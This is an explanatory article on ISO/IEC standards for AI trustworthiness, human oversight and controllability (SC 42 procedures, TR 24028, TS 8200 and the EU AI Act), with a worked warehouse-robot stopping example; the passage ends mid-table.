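# ISO/IEC standards for AI trustworthiness, human oversight and controllability, and their role in legal compliance

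## What ISO/IEC standards are and which ones cover AI

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules or guidance for a product, process or organisation, agreed by consensus among the members of a recognised body. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish many of the standards that industry uses worldwide. The IEC handles electrical and electronic technology. Both are associations of national standards organisations, one from each country. ISO's members include the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and Germany's DIN. Both associations cover information technology, so they run a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1, whose standards carry both names, as in "ISO/IEC 42001".

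In 2017 JTC 1 resolved to add a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). It first met in Beijing in April 2018, and ISO and IEC finished ratifying it the following month. SC 42 writes JTC 1's AI standards and advises the other ISO and IEC committees that apply AI in their own fields. Most of its documents are therefore general. The same text on risk management is meant for both banks and hospitals, and the committees for financial services or health informatics can build on it. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 40 published documents and 61 active projects, 17 of them new since the previous year's plan.

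Only national bodies, not companies or governments, vote in SC 42, and each country has one vote. Under Part 1 of the Directives, the rulebook ISO and IEC share, each national body chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member) or an observing member (O-member) (ISO/IEC, 2026). A P-member must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An O-member receives the documents and may comment on them. A P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder and, if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, becomes an O-member. In September 2025 SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members. National bodies run mirror committees at home to work out their country's position. In Germany, a DIN group on trustworthiness does this for the project on human oversight.

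### From proposal to publication

Every new standard starts as a proposal. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also nominate experts to do the work. A national body that votes no has to give its reasons, or its vote does not count.

Experts in a working group write the working draft (WD), acting in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries. Once they agree on a text, it goes to the whole subcommittee as a committee draft (CD), and the national bodies have eight to sixteen weeks to comment. National bodies have the most influence on the technical content at this stage. The committee must respond to every comment, and it circulates revised drafts until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained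 opposition to substantial issues", and add that it need not mean unanimity. Under the 2026 rules, the chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree.

The text then becomes an enquiry draft, formally called a draft International Standard (DIS), and every national body may vote on it, including those that take no part in SC 42. Approval requires 75% of the member bodies casting a vote, according to ISO (2026). A final draft (FDIS) then needs the same majority in a second ballot, which lasts six weeks under the new Directives, as reproduced by Japan's standards bodies, JISC/JSA (2026). If it passes, ISO publishes the standard.

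The new rulebook, which took effect on 5 October 2026, sets a single deadline for projects. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year (ISO, 2026). From May 2027, each published document will also have a "stability date", by which its committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it.

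Work on ISO/IEC 42105, SC 42's draft guidance on human oversight (ISO/IEC, 2025), began on 21 August 2023, according to DIN's project register. The committee draft went out sixteen months later, on 20 December 2024, and the twelve-week enquiry ballot opened on 24 November 2025. By 22 June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed the project at stage 50.00, which means that ISO had registered the final draft for formal approval. The project reached that stage at most 34 months after it began, so it would have narrowly met the new deadline.

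42105 has therefore moved past the enquiry draft, but it was still unpublished at the start of August 2026. ISO's list for July does not include it among the final drafts sent out for a vote that month or among the new standards. The closest precedent is ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, which reached the same stage on 18 October 2024 and was published on 28 May 2025, a little over seven months later. The same interval would bring 42105 out by early 2027, though a single precedent is weak evidence. Its substance is unlikely to change much now, because national bodies vote yes or no on a finished text at this stage. An organisation that claims today to follow "the ISO standard on human oversight" can still only be following a draft.

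### Document types, and the difference between "shall" and "should"

SC 42 publishes three main kinds of document. An International Standard has been through the full procedure, with both an enquiry ballot and an approval ballot. A Technical Specification (TS) is suited to subjects that are still developing or on which members cannot yet agree on a full standard. It may contain requirements, but it goes from committee draft to a single approval vote without an enquiry ballot. A Technical Report (TR) contains only information, such as a survey of the state of the art, and no requirements.

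A Technical Specification is often a step towards an International Standard. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 published TS 4213, on measuring the performance of machine learning classifiers, in 2022. In July 2026 ISO put its successor, a draft International Standard with a wider scope, to a vote. The working group on functional safety has similar plans for its TS 22440 series, which may become an International Standard in its second edition.

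For legal purposes, a document's verbs matter more than its type. The drafting rules in Part 2 of the Directives give each verb a fixed meaning. "Shall" marks a requirement, which is a checkable criterion that an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. "Can" means only that something is possible.

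If a clause read "The operator shall be able to stop the system from the control panel", an auditor could press the stop button, and the organisation would fail the clause if the system kept running. If the clause used "should" instead of "shall", an organisation without a stop button could explain that it had chosen another safeguard, and the auditor would have no failure to record. With "can", the clause would only mention a stop button as one option, so there would be nothing to audit.

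A full International Standard is often no stricter than a Technical Specification. ISO/IEC 42005 is an International Standard, but according to its scope, it "provides guidance". The planned scope of ISO/IEC 42105, published with the enquiry draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), is likewise "guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems". ISO/IEC 42001, however, "specifies the requirements" for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. An auditor can therefore certify a company against 42001, but not against guidance, even if the guidance is published as an International Standard. A contract could still require a supplier to "follow" a guidance text, but the parties would have to decide what counts as a breach.

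### The AI standards

The table lists the ten SC 42 documents that deal most directly with trustworthiness, human control, transparency and risk. The stages are from ISO's catalogue on 22 June 2026, where 60.60 means published.

| Number | Year | Document type | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | International Standard | AI concepts and terminology | Published (60.60); two amendments in progress |
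| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | 2020 | Technical Report | Overview of trustworthiness in AI | Published (60.60) |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | 2024 | Technical Specification | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published (60.60) |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | None yet | International Standard, in draft | Guidance for human oversight of AI systems | Final draft registered (50.00) |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | 2025 | Technical Specification | Explainability and interpretability of models and systems | Published (60.60) |
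| ISO/IEC 12792 | 2025 | International Standard | Transparency taxonomy of AI systems | Published (60.60) |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | International Standard | Guidance on AI risk management | Published (60.60) |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | International Standard | AI system impact assessment | Published (60.60) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | International Standard | AI management system | Published (60.60) |
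| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | International Standard | Requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Published (60.60) |

Only two of the ten, 42001 and 42006, are described as setting requirements in their title or scope. The requirements in 42001 apply to an organisation's processes and those in 42006 to the firms that certify such organisations, so neither covers how an AI system behaves. TS 8200 is the closest to a specification for the system itself. ISO/IEC (2024) describe it as a "basic framework" for achieving controllability, the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in a system's functioning. It covers, among other things, how control passes from the system to a person and the cost of that transfer. The guidance in 42105 is intended to extend TS 8200.

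TR 24028 dates from 2020, and the catalogue shows no revision under way. The vocabulary in 22989 dates from 2022, and SC 42 is amending it to cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The enquiry ballot on that amendment has closed, and work on a second amendment has only begun. Beyond these ten documents, SC 42 has many related projects. A standard on logging has reached final draft, and one on schemes for assessing the conformity of AI systems has reached the enquiry stage. Projects on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and on reporting AI incidents are at an early stage.

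### The EU AI Act and the legal force of standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on standards of this kind more than any other law does. It sorts AI systems by risk and prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring (Article 5). High-risk systems (Article 6) are either safety-relevant parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Certain other systems, including chatbots and deepfake generators, are subject only to disclosure duties (Article 50), and most of the rest face few new obligations. General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider, who places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk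 management (Article 9), data governance (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), record-keeping (Article 12), transparency towards deployers (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The provider must also run a quality management system (Article 17). Deployers have duties too (Article 26), and some must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights (Article 27). According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), Article 14 entails design and information duties for the provider and operational duties for the deployer.

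These subjects overlap much with those in the table, but the overlap has no legal effect by itself. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards specifically to support the Act. Its draft on human oversight, which DIN (2026) lists as prEN 18229-3, is separate from 42105.

A voluntary standard can acquire legal force in three ways. A statute can make the standard's content part of a legal duty by citing it. A statute can also leave the standard voluntary but reward its use. EU law, for example, presumes that a product built to certain European standards complies with the law. Even if no statute mentions the standard, a court can treat it as evidence of what reasonable care required.

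## How the standards define trustworthiness

ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1 developed this definition by taking inventory of work on trustworthiness and combining the common elements. SC 42 used it in TR 24028, its 2020 overview of trustworthiness in AI, and then in 22989 in 2022, with only editorial changes. ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a trustworthiness vocabulary for IT in general, contains the same definition.

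Trustworthiness differs from trust, which TR 24028 defines as a person's degree of confidence that a system "will behave as intended". A person's trust in a system can be higher or lower than the system deserves. Scholars disagree about whether trustworthiness is an objective attribute of a system or a perception held by the people who rely on it. The ISO/IEC definition has elements of both views because it treats trustworthiness as an attribute of the system but measures it against what people expect.

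### Whose expectations count

India adopted TR 24028 word for word as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The standard defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected" by it. Stakeholders include those who supply data, those who develop, use or test systems, and "the broader society" in which a system operates.

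This breadth means that some stakeholders do not know the system exists. If an employer uses software to rank job applications, most applicants will have no expectations about it because they have never heard of it, so someone else has to work out what they would expect. TR 24028 partly acknowledges this difficulty. It counts associations that represent individuals among the stakeholders, but it does not require anyone to consult them.

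Expectations can also conflict. The employer may want a shortlist within minutes, while a rejected applicant wants a reason. TR 24028 contains no rule for deciding between them, but it recommends specifying "who trusts whom in what aspects of AI development and use", so that the parties can at least see where they differ. Research offers limited help because, as Hussain, Koutsikouri and Ljungberg note in *Exploring trustworthy artificial intelligence and its stakeholders*, the field lacks a comprehensive understanding of whom the existing frameworks matter to.

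A provider can also meet expectations by lowering them. TR 24028 recommends telling users what a system can realistically do and for which inputs its output is reliable, which is sensible because unrealistic expectations lead to misuse. But a mediocre system that is described accurately could then satisfy the definition more easily than a better system with exaggerated advertising.

### What makes them verifiable

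Both documents define verification as confirming through objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". An expectation therefore has to be written as a requirement before anyone can verify it. Chance (2023) likewise argues that, for autonomous systems, a clear specification of trustworthy behaviour has to come before verification and be separate from it.

For example, applicants might expect the ranking software to treat men and women alike. The developer might turn this into a requirement that the shares of equally qualified men and women on the shortlist differ by no more than two percentage points. A tester can then check the requirement against past applications. As a note in 22989 explains, the result shows only that the software meets the requirement. It doesn't show whether two points is the right limit, or whether the developer has measured "equally qualified"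 fairly. The standards have another term, validation, for confirming that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. TR 24028 summarises the difference as building the system right (verification) and building the right system (validation).

AI makes verification harder because testers often do not know what the correct output would be. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. One solution in TR 24028 is metamorphic testing, in which testers check how outputs change when inputs change. For example, nobody may know an applicant's correct credit score, but raising the applicant's income and changing nothing else should not normally lower the score. If it does, the tester has probably found a fault. TR 24028 also describes expert panels, public benchmarks, simulations, field trials and comparisons with human performance. All have limits; for instance, experts disagree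 and test conditions differ from actual use.

### Properties, threats and mitigations in TR 24028

A note to the definition lists twelve characteristics of trustworthiness: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. The words "for instance" show that the list is not exhaustive, and according to a further note, the relevant characteristics depend on the product and its context. Robustness, explainability, fairness and controllability are not in the list, although TR 24028 discusses them all elsewhere. TS 5723 has a longer list, which includes accuracy, robustness and controllability.

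Most of TR 24028 surveys what can go wrong and what developers can do about it. The table pairs the main examples of each, though loosely, because one measure can help against several problems.

| Threat or vulnerability | What goes wrong | Responses in TR 24028 |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates the training data so that the model learns badly | Filter out anomalous training data |
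| Adversarial attack | A slight change to an input, such as a traffic sign, causes a wrong classification | Defences exist, but new attacks often defeat them within weeks |
| Model stealing | An attacker sends many queries and trains a copy on the answers | None specific to this attack |
| Loss of privacy | AI identifies people by combining anonymised data from several sources | De-identification methods, and agreements on data use to manage the remaining risk |
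| Bias | Data, labels or design choices lead to worse treatment of some groups | Review of data sources, corrections during training, tests and trials |
| Unpredictability | People cannot tell what the system will do next | Tests under many conditions, fail-safes and override mechanisms |
| Opaqueness | Outsiders cannot see how a result came about | Transparency and explanations |
| Poor specification | Developers misjudge the conditions in which people will use the system | Requirements that testers can verify and validate |
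| Over-reliance and under-reliance | Users follow the system when it is wrong or override it when it is right | Clear information about capabilities, research on human factors |
| Hardware faults | Errors in memory or processors corrupt results | Redundant components and diagnostics |

TR 24028 covers security threats in more detail than the defences against them. Its chapter on mitigation has sections on transparency, privacy and hardware faults, but none on adversarial attacks or model stealing. It also warns that improving one property can cause problems elsewhere. People tend to rely too much on very reliable systems, as has happened in aviation, and attempts to reduce bias against one group have sometimes increased it against another.

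TR 24028 is a Technical Report, so it sets no requirements, and its scope excludes setting levels of trustworthiness. SC 42 wrote it partly to help standards committees find gaps. The report states in its conclusions that quantifiable measurements of quality for AI "are yet to be established". India adopted the text as a national standard without changing the wording, so the Indian version sets no requirements either.

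Some of TR 24028's definitions are out of date, although BSI's catalogue still listed the report as "Current" in July 2026, with no note of a review. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working document from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's trustworthiness group (WG 3), marks many of them as deprecated early versions. For example, TR 24028 defines bias as "favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others", while 22989 uses the more neutral "systematic difference in treatment". Under the newer definition, a medical model that deliberately treats children differently from adults is biased, but not necessarily unfair. 22989 is therefore the better source for a company that needs a definition for a contract.

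### From a property to a measurement

Software engineers already had the ISO/IEC series known as SQuaRE, which divides quality into characteristics and sub-characteristics and assigns measures to them. According to the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the series was not enough for AI because it was written for programs that follow explicit rules and store structured data, and because its data quality model did not cover bias in the data used to develop a system.

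ISO/IEC 25059, which SC 42 published in 2023, extends the SQuaRE model to AI systems. It adds robustness under reliability, user controllability and transparency under usability, and intervenability under security. Intervenability concerns whether an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. The standard also adds the mitigation of societal and ethical risks to the characteristics that evaluators assess when a system is in use. It supplies categories and definitions, but evaluators must choose their own measures and pass marks. A companion document, TS 25058, gives guidance on the evaluation.

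ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No one can test a system under all circumstances, so ISO/IEC TR 24028 narrows the definition according to the system's task. For a system that sorts inputs into classes, robustness means giving consistent classifications for known inputs and for other inputs "within a certain range".

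An evaluator could apply this to a model that recognises traffic signs. Suppose the evaluator takes 1,000 photographs and makes 20 altered versions of each, with specified amounts of blur, rain and glare. A photograph passes if the model gives all 20 versions the same label as the original. The measure is then:

*robustness score = photographs that pass ÷ photographs tested*

If 930 photographs pass, the score is 0.93. If the developer had set a minimum of 0.95 in advance, the model fails.

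The score depends on several choices that TR 24028 and 25059 leave to the evaluator. With heavier rain, for example, the same model might score 0.70. The test covers 20 alterations rather than "any circumstances", and a buyer who sees only the score cannot tell which alterations were used. The score also measures only consistency. A model that labels a stop sign as a speed limit in all 21 versions of a photograph passes on that photograph, so the evaluator needs a separate measure of accuracy.

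Other properties are harder to measure directly. For predictability, TR 24028 suggests asking people to guess a robot's next action, timing how quickly they recognise its intention, or recording how long they look at it. The last measure relies on people watching an unpredictable robot for longer, but they might also do so because the robot is new to them. Accountability is even harder to score, because it concerns who must answer for a result.

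### How the list compares with others

Two other lists have influenced AI policy. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, set out seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named seven characteristics in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The ISO/IEC column in the table refers to the twelve characteristics in the note to the definition.

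| Property | ISO/IEC | EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, reliability and security | Listed separately | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy | Listed | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Listed | Transparency | Accountable and transparent |
| Explainability | Not listed; 22989 discusses it | Part of transparency | Explainable and interpretable |
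| Accountability | Listed | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Fairness | Not listed; 22989 discusses it | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human oversight | Not listed; 22989 discusses controllability | Human agency and oversight | Not a separate characteristic |
| Effects on society and the environment | Not listed | Societal and environmental well-being | Not a separate characteristic |
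| Usability | Listed | Not a separate requirement | Not a separate characteristic |

The lists agree most on technical properties, and NIST takes its definitions of safety and reliability from TS 5723. The ISO/IEC list comes from general information technology, so it includes items such as availability and authenticity that apply equally to a payment system without AI. In *Information technology* (2023), ÚNMS SR's Slovak edition of ISO/IEC 22989, the chapter on trustworthiness is closer to the AI policy lists, with headings that include controllability, explainability, and bias and fairness.

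The three documents differ most in how they treat fundamental rights. The EU expert group derived its requirements from these rights and included them under human agency and oversight. NIST's framework does not list rights as a characteristic of trustworthiness, although it includes damage to civil liberties and rights among the possible harms. TR 24028 mentions rights only in passing, for example when discussing privacy. It cites a 2018 draft of the EU guidelines as an example of a list based on one particular set of values, and adds that Buddhism, Ubuntu or Shinto might lead to different views. A committee with members from dozens of countries would probably have struggled to agree on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as a foundation.

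The omission matters in practice because TR 24028 defines harm as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. An applicant whom software rejects because of her sex suffers none of these. The report's discussion of safety also covers "intangible harm", such as harm to social and cultural environments, but its definition of harm does not. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so a provider who looked only for harm as TR 24028 defines it would miss part of what the Act requires.

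### Meeting expectations and meeting the law

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) criticises the EU for treating trustworthiness as the same thing as acceptable risk. Under the Act, providers and regulators judge whether a system's risks are acceptable. Whether citizens trust the system, and have good reason to, depends on many other things, including their experience of the institution that uses it. The criticism concerns the Act, but the distinction also matters for the ISO/IEC definition, which refers to expectations and does not mention the law.

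Even strong evidence that a system meets its stakeholders' expectations does not show that it complies with the law. The Act prohibits workplace software that infers employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons, even if managers and staff are content with how it works. Conversely, a credit-scoring system could meet every legal requirement and still fall short of what most of the people it scores expect.

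ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary, not a test of legality. According to its scope, it "can be used in the development of other standards" and in communication between interested parties. For example, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability, adopts its terms and adds its own content. BSI's *Information technology* (2022), the British edition of 22989, carries a notice that compliance with a British Standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

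This reply answers the charge that the definition is wrong for its purpose, but the definition can be reused for other purposes. CEN approved 22989 as a European standard in June 2023 without modification, so its vocabulary is available to the committee that writes standards for the AI Act. Drafters could account for the law by counting regulators as stakeholders, as TR 24028 already does, and treating legal duties as regulators' expectations. But the definition gives no stakeholder priority over another, whereas a legal duty binds the provider even if every other stakeholder would prefer something else. A later standard that supports a law would have to state that legal duties take priority.

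## Controllability of automated systems

A company that cannot fully explain or verify a model can still make sure someone can stop it. Controllability is the property that makes such outside intervention possible, and the main standard on it is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The project began in August 2021, and ISO/IEC justified it by arguing that deep neural networks, which nobody can fully explain, make a system's behaviour uncertain and expose users to hazards they cannot predict.

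TS 8200 uses the engineering definition of control, in which someone monitors a system's output, compares it with the expected output and corrects any difference. In risk management standards, control means an organisation's power to restrict sources of risk. The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 also includes user controllability, but it emphasises the interface, such as whether an operator can find the stop button. TS 8200 is more about the functions behind the interface, such as whether the motor stops when the operator presses that button.

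The introduction to TS 8200 describes the document as guidance, but clause 7 contains general requirements. A supplier that claims to follow TS 8200 should therefore state which clauses it means.

### The two conditions

According to TS 8200, a system can be controllable if it can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which change its state.

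To control a warehouse robot from a control room, a supervisor needs both information about its position and a working remote stop. Without the position information, the supervisor cannot tell when to use the stop. Even with perfect video, the supervisor can only watch if the robot does not respond to the stop command. The table gives the definitions that TS 8200 builds on these conditions, with an example of each.

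| Term | Definition in TS 8200 | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | "authorized human or another external agent that performs a control" | The supervisor, or a separate automatic braking circuit |
| Control point | "part of the interface of a system where controls can be applied" | The remote stop, the speed setting, the steering |
| Span of control | The subset of control points on which a controller can act for a specific purpose | For an emergency stop, the brake and the motor switch |
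| Safe state | "state that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control" | Standing still in an empty aisle |
| Unsafe state | Any state that is not safe, including every uncertain state | Driving while a dirty sensor hides the aisle ahead |
| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions" | Driving with a dead radio link and failed brakes |

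TS 8200 describes how control works but does not specify who or what exercises it, so the controller need not be human. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control, and it counts the second as an external agent. A braking circuit inside a robot's casing can therefore be the controller.

A manufacturer could thus meet both conditions with a machine that no person can stop. This is sensible in an engineering document, since automatic brakes are often faster than people. But it means that evidence of controllability is not enough to show human oversight. TS 8200 calls controllability only a "technical prerequisite" for oversight. The definition of a controller also includes the word "authorized", so an intruder who takes over the robot's steering has the same powers as the supervisor without being a controller.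 Access to control points therefore needs protection.

Under TS 8200, designers can provide control through facilities built for the purpose, such as an emergency stop, or through ordinary functions that also serve it, such as sending a robot to its charging station. Control is effective if it has acceptable side effects, goes through the correct span of control and works as intended. Cutting the power to a whole warehouse to stop one robot would probably fail the first two conditions.

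### States and transitions

A state is a stage or phase of a system's operation, which shows in its internal parameters and observable behaviour. A robot's speed, for example, can take any value between zero and its maximum, but a supervisor cannot work with an infinite number of states. Designers therefore divide the range into a few states, such as driving, braking and stopped. TS 8200 recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough for tests, be observable to qualified people and be reachable through defined operations.

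A controller can observe a system's states by requesting values, receiving signals from the system or watching its physical behaviour. For example, a supervisor might query a robot's battery level, receive an alarm when a wheel slips and see on camera that the robot has stopped.

Whether a system is safe is separate from whether it does its job. A robot that stops in front of an empty cardboard box is safe but fails to do its job. A robot that carries out its delivery exactly as specified can still be in an unsafe state if the specification overlooked people who kneel to reach a low shelf. TS 8200 gives the example of software that wrongly predicts a high repayment risk and blocks a loan, which is a failure but not necessarily an unsafe state. This example fits the definition of a safe state poorly, because a wrongly refused loan is surely an unwanted consequence for the applicant. It makes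 more sense if "unsafe" means physically dangerous, but the definition is not limited to physical danger.

Under the strict rule that uncertain states are unsafe, designers have to treat the aisle as blocked if the robot's sensor fails and nobody can tell whether it is clear. The rule is harder to apply to deep learning. TS 8200 acknowledges that developers cannot determine all of a deep learning model's outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. Designers can still define states for the machine around the model. They may be unable to list everything a vision model might output, but they can make sure that every output leads to driving, braking or stopping.

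A system changes state because a controller instructs it to, because it meets a condition that its designers defined, or because an outside event forces the change. Some conditions are sufficient, such as a press of the emergency stop, which makes the robot brake. Others are necessary but not sufficient. For example, the robot can restart only when the aisle is clear, but the designers may also require the supervisor to release it.

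The change itself has a launching part and sometimes an adaptation part. In the launching part, the system starts internal operations, such as applying the brakes. In the adaptation part, it adjusts to how its surroundings react, for instance when a heavy load shifts forward. If the change fails, the system can return to its original state and stay there or retry. This works well for a software setting, but a robot that fails to brake would still be driving towards whatever made it brake, so designers need a second way to stop it.

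Some side effects remain even after a successful change. Stopping a system that has cut a sheet of steel in the wrong place does not restore the sheet. TS 8200 advises particular care over irreversible effects in material processing and manufacturing. The same concern applies to any system that sends, publishes or deletes something.

### How control passes from one controller to another

A transfer of control replaces one controller with another. It consists of disengagement, in which the old controller releases a set of control points, and engagement, in which the new one takes them over. Engagement can include confirming that the transfer has happened. Giving an instruction is a separate act, so a supervisor who has taken over a robot's brake still has to apply it to slow the robot.

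The order in which control is released and taken matters. If the automatic driver releases the steering before the supervisor takes it, nobody is steering for a moment. If the supervisor takes it first, the two may send conflicting commands. A confirmation helps avoid the gap in steering, because the automatic driver can keep control until the confirmation arrives. Resolving conflicting commands requires a rule about whose command prevails. Such a rule also matters for collaborative control, which TS 8200 covers separately.

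Both sides can be uncertain during the transfer. The robot's software may be unable to detect whether the supervisor is at the desk, and the supervisor may not understand why the robot has slowed down. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a Technical Report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the example of an automated car that drives slowly because there is black ice on the road. The driver, unaware of the ice, cannot see why the car is so cautious and takes over, which makes the situation more dangerous even though the transfer itself works perfectly.

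TS 8200 also distinguishes the cost of control from the cost of transferring it. Cost includes time, space, energy, materials and effects on the surroundings. If the supervisor stops the robot and blocks an aisle for ten minutes, the lost deliveries are a cost of control. The seconds the supervisor needs to understand the situation and take over are a cost of transfer. According to the introduction, a transfer ideally stays within reasonable limits and interrupts both sides as little as possible. What counts as reasonable depends on how much time there is to prevent harm.

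### A handover with five seconds to spare

Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a person standing 10 metres away. It would reach the person in 5 seconds. The designers plan to alert the supervisor, who will take over and brake.

| Step | Time | Distance covered | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor detects the person | 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 9.0 m |
| Alert reaches the supervisor | 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 8.0 m |
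| Supervisor takes over | 3.0 s | 6.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Stop command reaches the robot | 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Robot brakes evenly to a halt | 0.7 s | 0.7 m | 0.3 m |

The steps take 5.2 seconds in total, which seems too long. But the robot slows down as it brakes, so it covers less ground in the last step than it would at full speed:

*stopping distance = speed × time before braking + ½ × speed × braking time*

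With these figures, the stopping distance is 2 × 4.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.7 = 9.7 metres, so the robot stops 30 centimetres short of the person.

That margin is too small to rely on, because the plan works only if the supervisor is fast every time and the person stands still. The margin disappears if the supervisor needs 3.15 seconds instead of 3 to take over. At 3.5 seconds, the robot reaches the person at full speed just as the brakes engage. If the person also walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the two meet after about 3.3 seconds, while the supervisor is still taking over.

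The robot has to enter a safe state by itself before the supervisor takes over. If the sensor triggers the brakes directly, with the same 0.5 seconds each for detection and the command, the robot stops after 2.7 metres, with 7.3 metres to spare. The supervisor can then spend a minute looking at the camera while the robot is stationary. The designers could use the following states and transitions.

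| From | What causes the change | To |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The sensor detects a person or stops giving clear readings | Braking |
| Braking | Speed reaches zero | Stopped |
| Braking | The brakes fail and the robot cannot execute any other stop command | Out of control |
| Stopped | The supervisor takes over the control points and confirms | Manual control |
| Manual control | The radio link fails | Braking |
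| Manual control | The aisle is clear and the supervisor hands back control | Driving |

Losing the radio link triggers the brakes, so a lost link alone does not put the robot out of control. The robot can leave the stopped state only through the supervisor, so it does not start again the moment a person steps aside. Restarting this way takes longer, and the operators of a busy warehouse might prefer an automatic restart after a delay.

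Standing still is a safe state for this robot in most places, though not in front of a fire exit during an evacuation. For a drone, stopping the motors would be one of the worst options. Designers therefore have to choose the safe state for each situation and check that the system can still reach it in time.

### Levels, learning systems and tests

TS 8200 includes a classification of controllability levels, which describe how far someone outside a system can intervene. These differ from the levels of automation in ISO/IEC 22989, which describe how much a system does without help and run from no automation through assistance and partial, conditional, high and full automation to autonomy. A driverless metro with an emergency stop on every platform is highly automated but easy to stop, while a lane-keeping assistant that the driver cannot switch off automates little but is hard to control.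 TS 8200 treats controllability as important at every level of automation.

The two scales meet at certain points. Conditional automation requires an external agent to be ready to take over when necessary, so it depends on a workable transfer of control. At the top of the automation scale, 22989 reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goals or area of operation without external intervention, control or oversight. Such a system is uncontrollable almost by definition. Most products that their makers call autonomous are only highly or fully automated in 22989's terms.

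TS 8200 sets separate requirements for systems that continue to learn after release. TR 5469 explains that these systems can move away from their original specification, so the results of tests run before release may no longer fully apply. If the warehouse robot learns to take corners faster, for example, its braking distance grows and the designers' figure of 2.7 metres becomes wrong, even though the brakes haven't changed. The designers could repeat the stopping tests after every update, or keep speed limits outside the part that learns. For safety-related uses, the example classification in TR 5469 allows learning during operation only where the AI has no effect on a safety function.

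TS 8200 covers controllability from a system's inception through design, development, verification and validation. Verification includes functional and non-functional tests. For a warehouse robot, a functional test would check that the stop command works in every moving state. A non-functional test could measure how quickly the command takes effect when the robot has a full load and a weak radio signal. Validation would address whether these are the right tests for a warehouse with people in it.

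TS 8200 also provides for retrospective validation, which in ordinary engineering usage means judging a system by the records of its past operation. Such records would be especially useful for transfers of control. If the warehouse's logs showed that supervisors take 3 seconds to respond in the morning but 6 at night, the design would need revision even if it had passed every laboratory test. Two annexes give examples of how to document verification and validation results, which should help buyers decide what to request from a supplier.

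### Functional safety

Engineers had methods for bringing dangerous machines to a safe state long before TS 8200. Their discipline, functional safety, covers the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its basic standard is the IEC 61508 series. A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state in response to a specific hazardous event, so the robot's automatic stop is one.

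IEC 61508 recognises an order of priority for reducing risk. Engineers first try to make the design safe, for example by limiting a robot to a very low speed. They then add guards and protective devices, such as automatic brakes. The last step is to give users information, such as a warning sign. Functional safety belongs to the second step.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. They are designed for software that engineers check against a written specification, whereas machine learning derives much of a system's behaviour from data. TR 5469 gives an example classification that starts from the role of the AI.

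| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
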